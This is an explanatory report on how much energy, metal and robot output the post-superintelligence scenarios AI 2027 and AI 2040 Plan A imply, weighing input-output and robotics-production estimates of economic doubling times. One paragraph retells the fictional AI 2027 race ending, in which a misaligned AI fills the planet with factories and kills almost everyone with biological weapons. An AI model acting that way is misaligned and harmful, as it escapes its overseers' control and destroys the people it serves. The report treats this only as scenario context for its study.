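# Energy and Raw Materials for the Industrial Expansion Depicted After Superintelligence

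## What the scenarios depict and how their quantities are measured

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Forecasters who take the idea seriously often expect its effects to spread quickly from software to industry. The AI would design robots and direct people in building the factories to make them. Those robots would then build more factories, along with the mines and power plants to supply them. The result would be a robot economy, in which AI and robots run the factories, mines, power plants and machines, and most of the output goes into building more of them. In the scenarios below, the robot economy doubles in about a year or less, compared with roughly twenty years for today's economy.

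Growth at that pace would need electricity, steel, aluminium, copper and many minor metals in amounts that nobody has ever produced, and people who have studied the question disagree about whether supply would keep up. Judging between these views requires knowing what the scenarios claim in physical terms, but they contain few such claims.

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027, and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts that system down, rebuilds with a safer design and continues. *AI 2027* recommends neither. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his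 co-authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The start date matters less for questions about copper and electricity than the rates of expansion, which would be just as demanding if the expansion began in 2035.

### Robots that build robots

The physical expansion in the race ending begins in 2028. The United States and China each set up special economic zones, where the AI acts as central planner and the government waives its usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs move in for the wages. Humans still do much of the assembly, with the AI instructing them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI-directed human labour as the first of three stages, followed by fully autonomous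 robot factories and then nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale.

Most of the new capacity in the zones goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that a fully self-sufficient zone economy would double in about a year. The zone economy in the story doubles somewhat faster because it can trade with the human economy around it.

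By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded and new ones open all over the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled these too, along with large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the areas where people live, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By 2035 trillions of tons of planetary material circle the sun as rings of satellites.

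The slowdown ending describes where the first robots come from. American factories build about a million cars a month, and the AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts on this in February 2028, and projections put output at a million robots a month by the middle of the year. Oddly, that is about six months earlier than in the race ending. The total includes humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. In this account the bottleneck is "physical", not a matter of design, because someone has to buy and assemble the equipment, then make and transport the machines. The account contains almost nothing on energy, apart from one mention of fusion power in a list of things that become commonplace in 2029.

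The AI Futures Project concedes that no one has ever converted assembly lines as quickly as its scenario depicts. The scenario is modeled on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, but the conversion happens about five times faster. The Project justifies this speed by supposing that almost a million superintelligences supervise the work, each able to talk a worker through every step while keeping track of every supplier.

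For the yearly doubling, the paper compares a factory's weight with the weight of what it produces. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. The paper estimates the factory's weight from the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. Scaling by floor area gives about 590,000 tons for the factory, so it produces its own weight in cars in roughly five months. The time would be even shorter if the factory is lighter per square foot than a skyscraper, as it probably is.

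This seems a reasonable check on the last step of production, but it leaves out the rest of the chain. A car factory mostly assembles parts and sheet metal made elsewhere, and the calculation includes none of the steelworks, mines, parts suppliers and power plants behind it. An economy that has to copy all of those will take longer to double than the factory alone. The growth models behind the yearly doubling are meant to cover the whole chain.

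The authors also describe overall economic growth in their story as speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32 (10^1.5). An economy that doubled every twenty years would then double every 0.63 years, a little under eight months. They mention much faster possibilities, such as robots that reproduce in weeks, as some insects do, or an engineered alga that doubles twice a day, but neither ending relies on these.

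The authors discuss raw materials in a footnote and do not think the robot economy would run out of them. They expect human mines to supply it at first. By the time it outgrows those mines, they expect superintelligences to have found new deposits and developed ways to exploit them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed or chemical processes that convert ore more efficiently. They also expect the factories to have built mining equipment, solar panels and "possibly" fusion plants well ahead of demand. This may be right, but it depends on future inventions, and the authors give no tonnage that anyone could check.

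The stated robot output, even after growing at the stated rates, falls far short of the trillions of tons depicted in orbit. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If each weighed as much as a Tesla, yearly output at the end of 2028 would be 24 million tons. Doubling every year would raise that to about 3 billion tons a year by the end of 2035, and doubling every 0.63 years would raise it to around 50 billion. This is not strictly a contradiction, because robots are only part of what such an economy would make, and miners move much more rock than they turn into machines. But the satellite rings would require either growth well above the stated rate or the launch of nearly raw material, so they do not follow from a million robots a month.

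### Growth under a cap

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It sets out what the group thinks governments should do, which is quite different from what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back the most capable systems, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan that holds AI back but still allows AI at the level of top human geniuses from the mid-2030s, with the economy growing at double-digit and even triple-digit yearly rates. The participating countries confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all of them can monitor. Part of the reason is military, since if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would pull ahead by a factor of nine within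 a decade.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario's main physical figures. The countries limit their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion chips equivalent to the H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia. Demand exceeds the cap by so much that permits cost on the order of $200,000 per robot.

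AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes in one calculation that a robot costs $30,000, so the permit would cost nearly seven times as much as the robot. The permit is the binding input, meaning the one whose supply limits output while the others are still sufficient, so Plan A provides little evidence about whether copper or electricity would have stopped the expansion sooner. Its growth rates already reflect deliberate government limits on robots, and the reviewer on LessWrong expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly.

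According to a footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP grows "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. This must be a slip for 200-fold, because in the same footnote the average person's real wealth rises about 200 times while the population barely changes. A 200-fold rise over ten years is 7.6 doublings, or one every 1.3 years, which means growth of 70% a year.

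The figure roughly agrees with Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode on the plan, which gives growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, with nations capping themselves at one doubling a year. If growth held at 85% from 2033 to the end of 2039, output would rise 74-fold in those seven years. The remaining factor of 2.7 would require growth of about 39% a year in the first three years of the decade, which looks like a plausible run-up. A limit of one doubling a year for the economy does not necessarily conflict with fourfold growth for robots and chips, since these start as a small part of the total.

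GDP is a poor guide to the tonnage of materials an economy uses. It measures the value of what people buy, and better software or medicine can multiply that value with hardly any extra metal. In the plan, according to Astral Codex Ten, governments pay every citizen a dividend tied to the amount of computing power, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for extreme deflation. Steel production need not rise 64-fold in those two years just because the dividend does. A 200-fold rise in world GDP likewise need not require 200 times as much copper, so any estimate of materials has to start from the robots, factories and power plants themselves.

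### Which quantities have to be derived

In the table, "stated" marks a figure that the scenario gives, "implied" marks one that follows from stated figures by simple arithmetic, and "absent" marks a quantity with neither. The entries for Plan A are based on the passages that its reviewers and readers quote.

| Scenario | Robots | Power | Metals | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending (2025) | Stated: a million a month by the end of 2028 | Stated for AI data centres in 2026 (38 GW worldwide); absent for the robot economy | Absent; the only mass is "trillions of tons" in space by 2035 | Stated: doubling in about a year or less. Implied: 0.63 years |
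| Slowdown ending (2025) | Stated: 100,000 a month from a tenth of US car factories, a million a month projected by mid-2028 | Absent; fusion appears without a figure | Absent | Implied: 0.63 years, from the appendix common to both endings |
| Plan A (2026) | Stated: US cap of 80 million in 2032, production growing at most fourfold a year | Implied for chips only: up to 3.5 TW in the US in 2032 | Absent | Stated: world GDP up 200-fold in the 2030s. Implied: doubling every 1.3 years |

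Plan A's implied power demand is 3.5 TW, which is 5 billion chips multiplied by the 700 watts that a single H100 can draw. That is 2.6 times the 1.34 TW of generating capacity that AI Futures Project gives for the whole United States in 2026. The real demand would be lower because newer chips do more work per watt.

Otherwise, the scenarios give robot counts and growth rates but almost no figures for mass or power. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, though sympathetic, makes a related complaint that the plan should have explained its robotics forecasts in more detail. Most of the energy and material requirements must therefore be estimated from outside the scenarios, and the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions used. The type of robot alone makes a large difference. If the 12 million robots a year at the end of 2028 were all 60-kilogram humanoids, they would weigh 0.7 million tonnes.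 If they were all two-tonne vehicles, they would weigh 24 million tonnes. The scenario counts both kinds as robots and gives no proportions, so the demand for metal is uncertain by a factor of more than thirty, even without including the factories.

### Power, stocks, reserves and doubling times

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) over the 8,760 hours in a year.

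A power plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at any moment, and its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum. Solar panels produce nothing at night and less under cloud, so a solar farm might have a capacity factor of 20%. At that capacity factor, a factory that needs 1 GW around the clock requires 5 GW of panels and some way to store electricity.

Confusing capacity with average output can mislead. The AI Futures Project puts AI's share of American power in 2026 at 2.5%, dividing 33 GW of demand by 1.34 TW of capacity. But if American plants run at 40% of capacity on average, they deliver 0.54 TW, and data centres drawing 33 GW all year would use 6% of that. If the story's solar panels in 2030 covered a million square kilometres of prairie, with 100 watts of capacity per square metre of land, they would have a capacity of roughly 100 TW and an average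 output of roughly 20 TW. Both the area and the density are assumptions, because the story gives neither.

Yearly output also differs from accumulated stock. If a country builds 12 million robots this year, after building 6 million last year, 3 million the year before and so on, it has built just under 24 million in total, about half of them this year. Plan A's cap of 80 million could refer to either quantity. If the cap is on a stock that has just quadrupled, 60 million of those robots are new, whereas all 80 million are new if it is on a year's production.

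Recycling can supply a much smaller share of the metal needed by an economy that doubles every year than by one that grows slowly, because most of the fast-growing economy's stock is too new to scrap. If robots last five years and output doubles yearly, the robots scrapped today were built when factories made one thirty-second of what they make now. Even perfect recycling would cover only about 3% of the metal for new robots.

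Almost all the metal must then come out of the ground. Estimates of metal in the ground distinguish reserves from resources. Reserves are what miners can extract profitably today, while resources also include deposits that may become minable later. Suppose geologists know of 100 million tonnes of a metal, of which 30 million can be mined profitably at the current price. Those 30 million are the reserves. If robots made digging cheaper, part of the other 70 million would become reserves without anyone finding a new deposit. Published reserves are therefore a poor measure of how much metal can ultimately be mined. They also don't show how fast it can be mined, which depends on how many mines are open and on the lead time, the interval between deciding to build a mine, plant or factory and getting its first output.

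Material intensity is the mass of a material in one unit of something, such as kilograms of copper per robot or per kilowatt of solar capacity. At 5 kilograms of copper per robot (again an invented figure), 12 million robots would need 60,000 tonnes. Better design can lower the intensity, and superintelligent engineers would presumably be good at it. But halving the copper in each robot offsets only one doubling of output, so in an economy that doubles every year, it delays the growth in copper demand by one year.

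The last measure is doubling time. At a continuous growth rate *r*, it equals 0.69/*r*, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If *g* is the growth over a whole year, it equals 0.69/ln(1 + *g*). For growth of 70% a year, this is 0.69/0.53, or 1.3 years. Differences that look small in the first column below become very large over a decade.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Increase over ten years |
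|---|---|---|
| 20 years (today's economy) | 3.5% | 1.4-fold |
| 10 years (roughly the fastest-growing countries) | 7% | 2-fold |
| 1.3 years (world GDP in Plan A) | 70% | 200-fold |
| 1 year (self-sufficient zones in the race ending) | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 0.63 years (implied by the 1.5 orders of magnitude) | 200% | nearly 60,000-fold |
| 0.5 years (Plan A's limit on robot and chip production) | 300% | about a million-fold |

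Growth at the rates in the lower rows would reach some limit before a full decade had passed, so those rows are not forecasts for the whole period. They do show why reserves in the ground offer less security than their size suggests. If use doubles annually, a reserve that would last forty years at the present rate runs out in the sixth year, because consumption goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Doubling the reserve adds only one year. Long lead times cause a similar problem. In an economy that doubles every year, a mine that takes ten years to open would start production when demand was about a thousand times what it was when the mine was approved.

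### Three views on whether resources would hold growth back

The scenarios assume a supply that others have tried to estimate, with three broad results. AI Frontiers and Forethought are optimistic, arguing that robots building robots could double physical output about every year, and later faster, before resource limits stopped the growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds the early limit in manufacturing. Output cannot rise much above current trends until new factories open, and a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year for now. Some of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were the most sceptical, arguing that energy, chips, other commodities and construction times limit economic growth itself.

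## The case that resources allow the economy to double about every year

Optimists about the robot economy start from the time that factories and machines take to produce goods worth as much as themselves, rather than from the amount of copper in the ground. They then ask whether costlier materials would lengthen that time. They think today's economy grows far more slowly than this time would allow because a new factory is useless without people to staff it. AI Frontiers points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If factories could make robot workers as well as goods, much more of the output could go into expansion.

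### How long capital takes to produce its own value

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a simple version of this estimate for Forethought in May 2025, in a self-described rough research note. They assumed today's machines, run by cheap and abundant AI. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of their output minus what they paid for materials and services. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, evidently a slip.) At that rate manufacturers take 2.1 years to add as much value as their plant and equipment is worth, so Davidson and Hadshar use two years as a first guess at the doubling time.

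Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate. They consider it a small problem that complex factories often take more than a year to build. Robots would cost something, though less than human workers, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh that cost. They estimate that better management by AI would then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This last adjustment matters most and has the weakest support. Studies of how far the best workers and firms outperform the average suggested a sixfold gain, which Davidson and Hadshar cut to two- to fourfold because new factories are hard to build quickly.

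Two years is a slightly pessimistic starting estimate. If every new machine starts producing immediately, capital grows at a continuous rate of 48% a year (2.6/5.4) and doubles in 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only a small yearly charge for the factory. If makers normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, an economy doubling every year would have to recover it about ten times as quickly. With this correction, the estimate becomes one to two years. They then halve it, assuming that half the cost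 of a robot is human mental work, which AI would do almost for free. They trust this method less than the first, but it also gives about a year.

The first doubling would take around a year according to the note's main text, but "a few years" according to the end of its appendix. Either would be fast by past standards. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

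Later doublings would be quicker because robots would become cheaper to make. If a robot takes half as much effort to build, the same factories make twice as many and the growth rate doubles. How soon this happens depends on the experience curve, which relates the cost of a product to how much of it an industry has already made. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, hardware makers had to double production 1 to 2.5 times to halve their costs, and energy industries 2 to 10 times. The economy as a whole needed three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

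If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total stays under six years however many doublings one adds, so some other limit has to take over before then. Because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the fastest that robots might double.

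This acceleration is less certain than the first doubling. The economy-wide figure of three relates costs to cumulative research spending rather than production, so it applies here only if research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. Cheaper robots would also help less if mines and power plants stayed as expensive. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one type of capital with a slow experience curve could hold back everything else.

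Forethought treats resources briefly, guessing in a footnote that they will not be a bottleneck because shortages have never capped GDP growth. People have always found ways to use less of a material, replace it or mine it more cheaply. One reader replied that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where the food supply held population and output down. The historical record is also weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because it comes mostly from economies that grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to find each substitute. An estimate based on manufacturing alone leaves out the mines and power plants that would have to keep up.

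### The input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them. He wrote the AI Frontiers essay, but the full calculation is in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The calculation relies on input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to AI Frontiers, came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the tables, most recently for 2017.

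Each column of the table lists how many cents of each input go into a dollar of an industry's output. For aluminium smelting, the inputs include ore, electricity and machining. Binder combines these figures with accounts of the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industry depends on, which raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

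Other industries use up part of an industry's output as inputs, part replaces worn-out capital, part becomes new capital, and households consume the rest. (Binder leaves out foreign trade.) Growth is fastest when households consume nothing, because everything left after supplying inputs and replacing worn-out capital can then become new capital.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an invented economy with a single product that serves as both material and machine. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of inputs and *d* dollars of replacements for worn-out capital, and requires a stock of *k* dollars of capital. To grow at a rate *g*, the economy must add *gk* dollars of capital per dollar of output. Output then equals its uses when

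1 = *a* + *d* + *gk*, which gives *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*.

If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, then 40 cents of every dollar remain for new capital. Since 50 cents of capital supports a dollar of yearly output, 40 cents of new capital adds 80 cents of yearly output. The economy grows at 0.8 a year and doubles in 0.69/0.8, or 0.87 years. If machines ran twice as many hours, *k* would halve and growth would double, as long as yearly wear per dollar of output stayed the same. Davidson and Hadshar's first guess uses nearly the same formula for manufacturing alone, with *d* set to zero.

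With 398 industries, *a*, *d* and *k* become tables *A*, *D* and *K*, with a row and a column for each industry, and output becomes a list *x* of what each one produces. The balance is now

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Growth depends on the proportions between industries as well as on the recipes. An economy with many machine-tool makers and few power plants can multiply its machine tools only until it runs out of electricity. In one set of proportions, all industries grow at the same rate and together use everything they make. No other mix can sustain faster growth with the same recipes. The growth rate in these proportions is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about such tables, guarantees that there is exactly one such set of proportions and one such rate.

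In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the American economy. Construction rises from just under 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Making robots takes up only 1.4% of output and running data centres 0.5%.

Binder calculates the growth rate for several levels of utilisation, meaning how fully plants use their equipment. Emergency utilisation is what plants could achieve in a wartime mobilisation, working day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Round-the-clock utilisation means running every hour of the week without stopping. He expects a robot economy's utilisation to fall between the two. Each row of the table adds a cost to those above it. The figures are continuous growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

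| | Today's hours | Emergency utilisation | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.82) | 1.38 (0.50) |
| Paying for robots and computers | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.88) | 1.26 (0.55) |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (0.99) | 1.20 (0.58) |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.73) |
| Households consume part of output | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

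The headline result is in the fourth row: a doubling in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation, or about nine months round the clock.

Replacing workers costs surprisingly little on Binder's assumptions. A $30,000 robot body running all day does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 computer server, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking for about 130. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years. AI Frontiers says a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with a fall of more than two-fifths.

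Delays slow growth because capital tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing. In the one-product economy, if new capital takes τ years to start working, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g*e^(*g*τ) = 0.8. A six-month wait lowers growth from 0.8 to 0.59 a year, and a two-year wait lowers it to 0.38. Each extra month of waiting lowers growth by less than the month before, because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting. For the headline estimate, Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month wait means a building takes a year to finish. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but Binder notes that most factories take one to two years.

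Consumption is harder to estimate. Binder uses a standard rule from growth theory, under which a society that could grow at *g* chooses to grow at (*g* − ρ)/θ. Here ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and θ reflects how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. The last row of the table fits ρ of about 0.1 and θ of about 1.5. AI Frontiers gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

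Binder suspects that competition would push reinvestment higher than the rule implies. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Rival governments may reinvest more for this reason, but that is a guess about politics, and the result depends more on consumption than on anything else in the table.

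Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed tables, and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years, so the United States is not an unusually favourable case. Germany was slowest at 1.8 years, and France was among the fastest at 1.0. He could not find reliable data for China, but he would expect somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour and less machinery.

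He also thinks that the 2017 recipes are too conservative. Companies chose them when labour was expensive, so they bought a lot of machinery to save a few workers. American tables from earlier decades support this, since by his calculation the Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. With cheap robot labour, factories could return to methods that tie up less capital. They could also do without offices and driver's cabs and use flimsier equipment, since an economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, when a thirty-year machine still has twenty years of use left.

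With changes like these, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some of the changes are better supported than others. A factory without office workers doesn't need offices, but the limits he sets on flimsier equipment are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, with no measurements behind them. The 2017 figures are better for comparison with other views.

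### Why dearer mining barely changes the result

Fast growth would push miners into poorer deposits, where each tonne of metal takes more digging and crushing. To represent this, Binder multiplies the capital that mines need and recalculates the growth rate. At emergency utilisation and before any delays, the economy grows at 0.788 a year. The rate falls to 0.786 if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need twice as much capital, and only to 0.751 if they need twenty times as much.

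This follows from the one-product formula, in which growth is inversely proportional to *k*, the capital needed per dollar of output. The drop from 0.788 to 0.786 implies that these mines account for only about a quarter of 1% of *k*, so making them require twenty times as much capital adds only about 5% to it. For the first several doublings, Binder considers two to three times the capital realistic for these metals, and about 1.5 times for iron. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. He thinks even that is an overestimate, because manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials where they could.

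This is a strong argument about cost, because only an enormous rise in the price of mining would slow the whole economy much, and nothing in the geology of the common metals suggests a rise that large in the first few doublings. But an input can be a small share of cost and still be essential. The recipes are fixed, so if one metal worth 1% of output failed to arrive, every factory that used it would have to stop. This never happens in Binder's steady state, because every mine is already open and the right size. In practice, new mines have long lead times, so a shortage of the metal could limit output for years even if it stayed affordable to mine.

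Fossil fuels differ from metals because oil and gas producers own much more capital than metal mines do. If oil and gas producers need twice as much capital, growth falls from 0.788 to 0.730 a year, and if they need ten times as much, it falls to 0.410. Binder expects oil to run short within the first few doublings, so he also models economies that run entirely on electricity. With costs projected for 2030 and no delays, these economies grow at 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries, and at 0.50 with nuclear power.

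Binder intends the third row of the table, which doubles the capital for mining and fuel, to cover the switch to renewable power as well as poorer ores. But that row shows growth of 0.70 at emergency utilisation, far above the growth of either electric economy, so the doubling in 1.2 years looks too fast for an economy that gives up fossil fuels using present methods. AI Frontiers puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one.

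### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right proportions. The American economy has far too many shops, homes and hospitals and far too few machine-tool factories to grow at that rate, so Binder built a second model to see how long the shift to those proportions would take. It has 71 industries instead of 398 because the full set made the computation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and where to build new capacity. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and households keep consuming what they consume now.

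Machinery and basic metals double within months because they are such a small part of today's economy that the planner can easily divert enough construction and equipment to them. Electricity and other utilities take years because they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy production takes longer to pay back its capital than any other industry he examines. He treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy. The table shows how many years utilities take after full automation to reach each multiple of today's output, assuming no construction delays.

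| | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Paying for robots and computers, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Paying for robots and computers, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The later doublings are faster because by then the economy has nearly reached the proportions at which it grows fastest. Realistic construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. If the economy also reinvests no more than half its output and new capital takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Even if the economy reinvests only 30% of its output and new capital takes a year to start working, utilities double within seven years.

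Reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not speed growth further, because the limit is then how quickly the makers of machinery and buildings can expand their own capacity. Scrapping homes and shops for parts would save a few months at most, since people are using them and little of their material would be useful in a factory.

A simpler model shows why a slow start might not matter much. Investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes. If they commit 13% of GDP, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they commit only 0.1%, it takes about twelve years, because a robot economy that starts 130 times smaller needs seven more doublings to make up the difference, each taking about a year.

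The planner is the least realistic part of the transition model. It has every recipe in advance and never builds a factory in the wrong place. Real investors would have to compete for the same equipment, and AI Frontiers expects them to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, making physical goods more expensive at first. Binder himself mentions that investors may be slow to redirect their money and that early automated construction may also be slow. He adds that the transition could be faster because the economy will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do every job. It is hard to know which effect would be larger.

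Even with the planner's help, Binder's model grows more slowly than the scenarios do in their opening years. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the zones open in 2028 and make a million robots a month by the end of that year. If monthly output doubled over the following year, the total would reach roughly 20 million by the end of 2029, about two years after the start. In Binder's model, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year, and utilities cannot double in the first two years even if the planner reinvests everything. The model therefore supports the scenario's eventual growth rate much better than its growth in the first two years, unless superintelligent engineers improve on 2017 methods very quickly.

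### Full automation and the limits of the tables

All of these results start from the day when machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy. Other jobs matter much less, because an economy that mostly builds factories needs few babysitters or singers and can grow quickly even if people keep those jobs.

Binder also addresses the possibility that a few industrial tasks resist automation. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, which is the time available to automate the remaining tasks. The argument assumes that the freed workers could do those tasks, which may be the most skilled ones. Binder also argues that slow adoption would delay the expansion without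 preventing it. This seems right about the long run, but the expansion could still begin with many years of slower growth.

Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder would probably accept part of this. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. But he claims that if full automation does happen, no combination of resource limits and construction delays could bring growth down to the few per cent that most economists expect.

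His own numbers support that claim fairly well. His results still give growth of roughly 0.11 a year, and a doubling in a little over six years, when scaled together for today's operating hours, robots and computers at ten times the expected cost, doubled capital for mining, construction delays, and households that consume according to his rule. This is much slower than his headline figure, but still about four to five times the growth rate of today's American economy.

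No such combination can include a shortage of something that the tables do not list separately. The entries are in dollars, and each industry is an average over many products. One category of mines, for example, covers iron, gold, silver and other ores, so the tables don't show whether one of those metals is scarce. Nor do they show a shortage of a computer chip that few factories can make. Because the model has no foreign trade, it also treats imported parts as if American industry could make them with its 2017 recipes. A dollar of machinery can stand for a steel frame or for the precision gearbox in a robot's elbow, and the calculation assumes that the supply of both can grow equally fast.

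## The case that factories and precision parts set the early pace

In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière estimate how many robots the world could build if robots became able to do most manual work within a few years, making demand nearly unlimited and money no obstacle. In their account, ordinary managers, engineers and workers run the expansion. Because the world already makes far more batteries and wiring than robots would need at first, they look to factories and precision parts for the early limits.

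### Robot output today

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière put little weight on this trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines cannot yet do much useful work. The quadruped trend is a better guide, since customers use those robots for inspection, security and surveillance.

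The humanoid trend has nearly held in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, and Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives Counterpoint's later total of over 38,000 by the end of September. If the last quarter only matches the third, shipments will reach about 54,000 for the year, a doubling time of roughly seven months.

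Most of these robots still do no industrial work. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives a similar total for the half-year but puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts robots hired for stage shows as commercial. The totals are also uncertain. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 for the same six months, with no explanation of the method. It also says that the manufacturer UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and could make over 6,000 a year by the end of that year. For now, a shortage of useful work seems to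 limit sales more than a shortage of parts.

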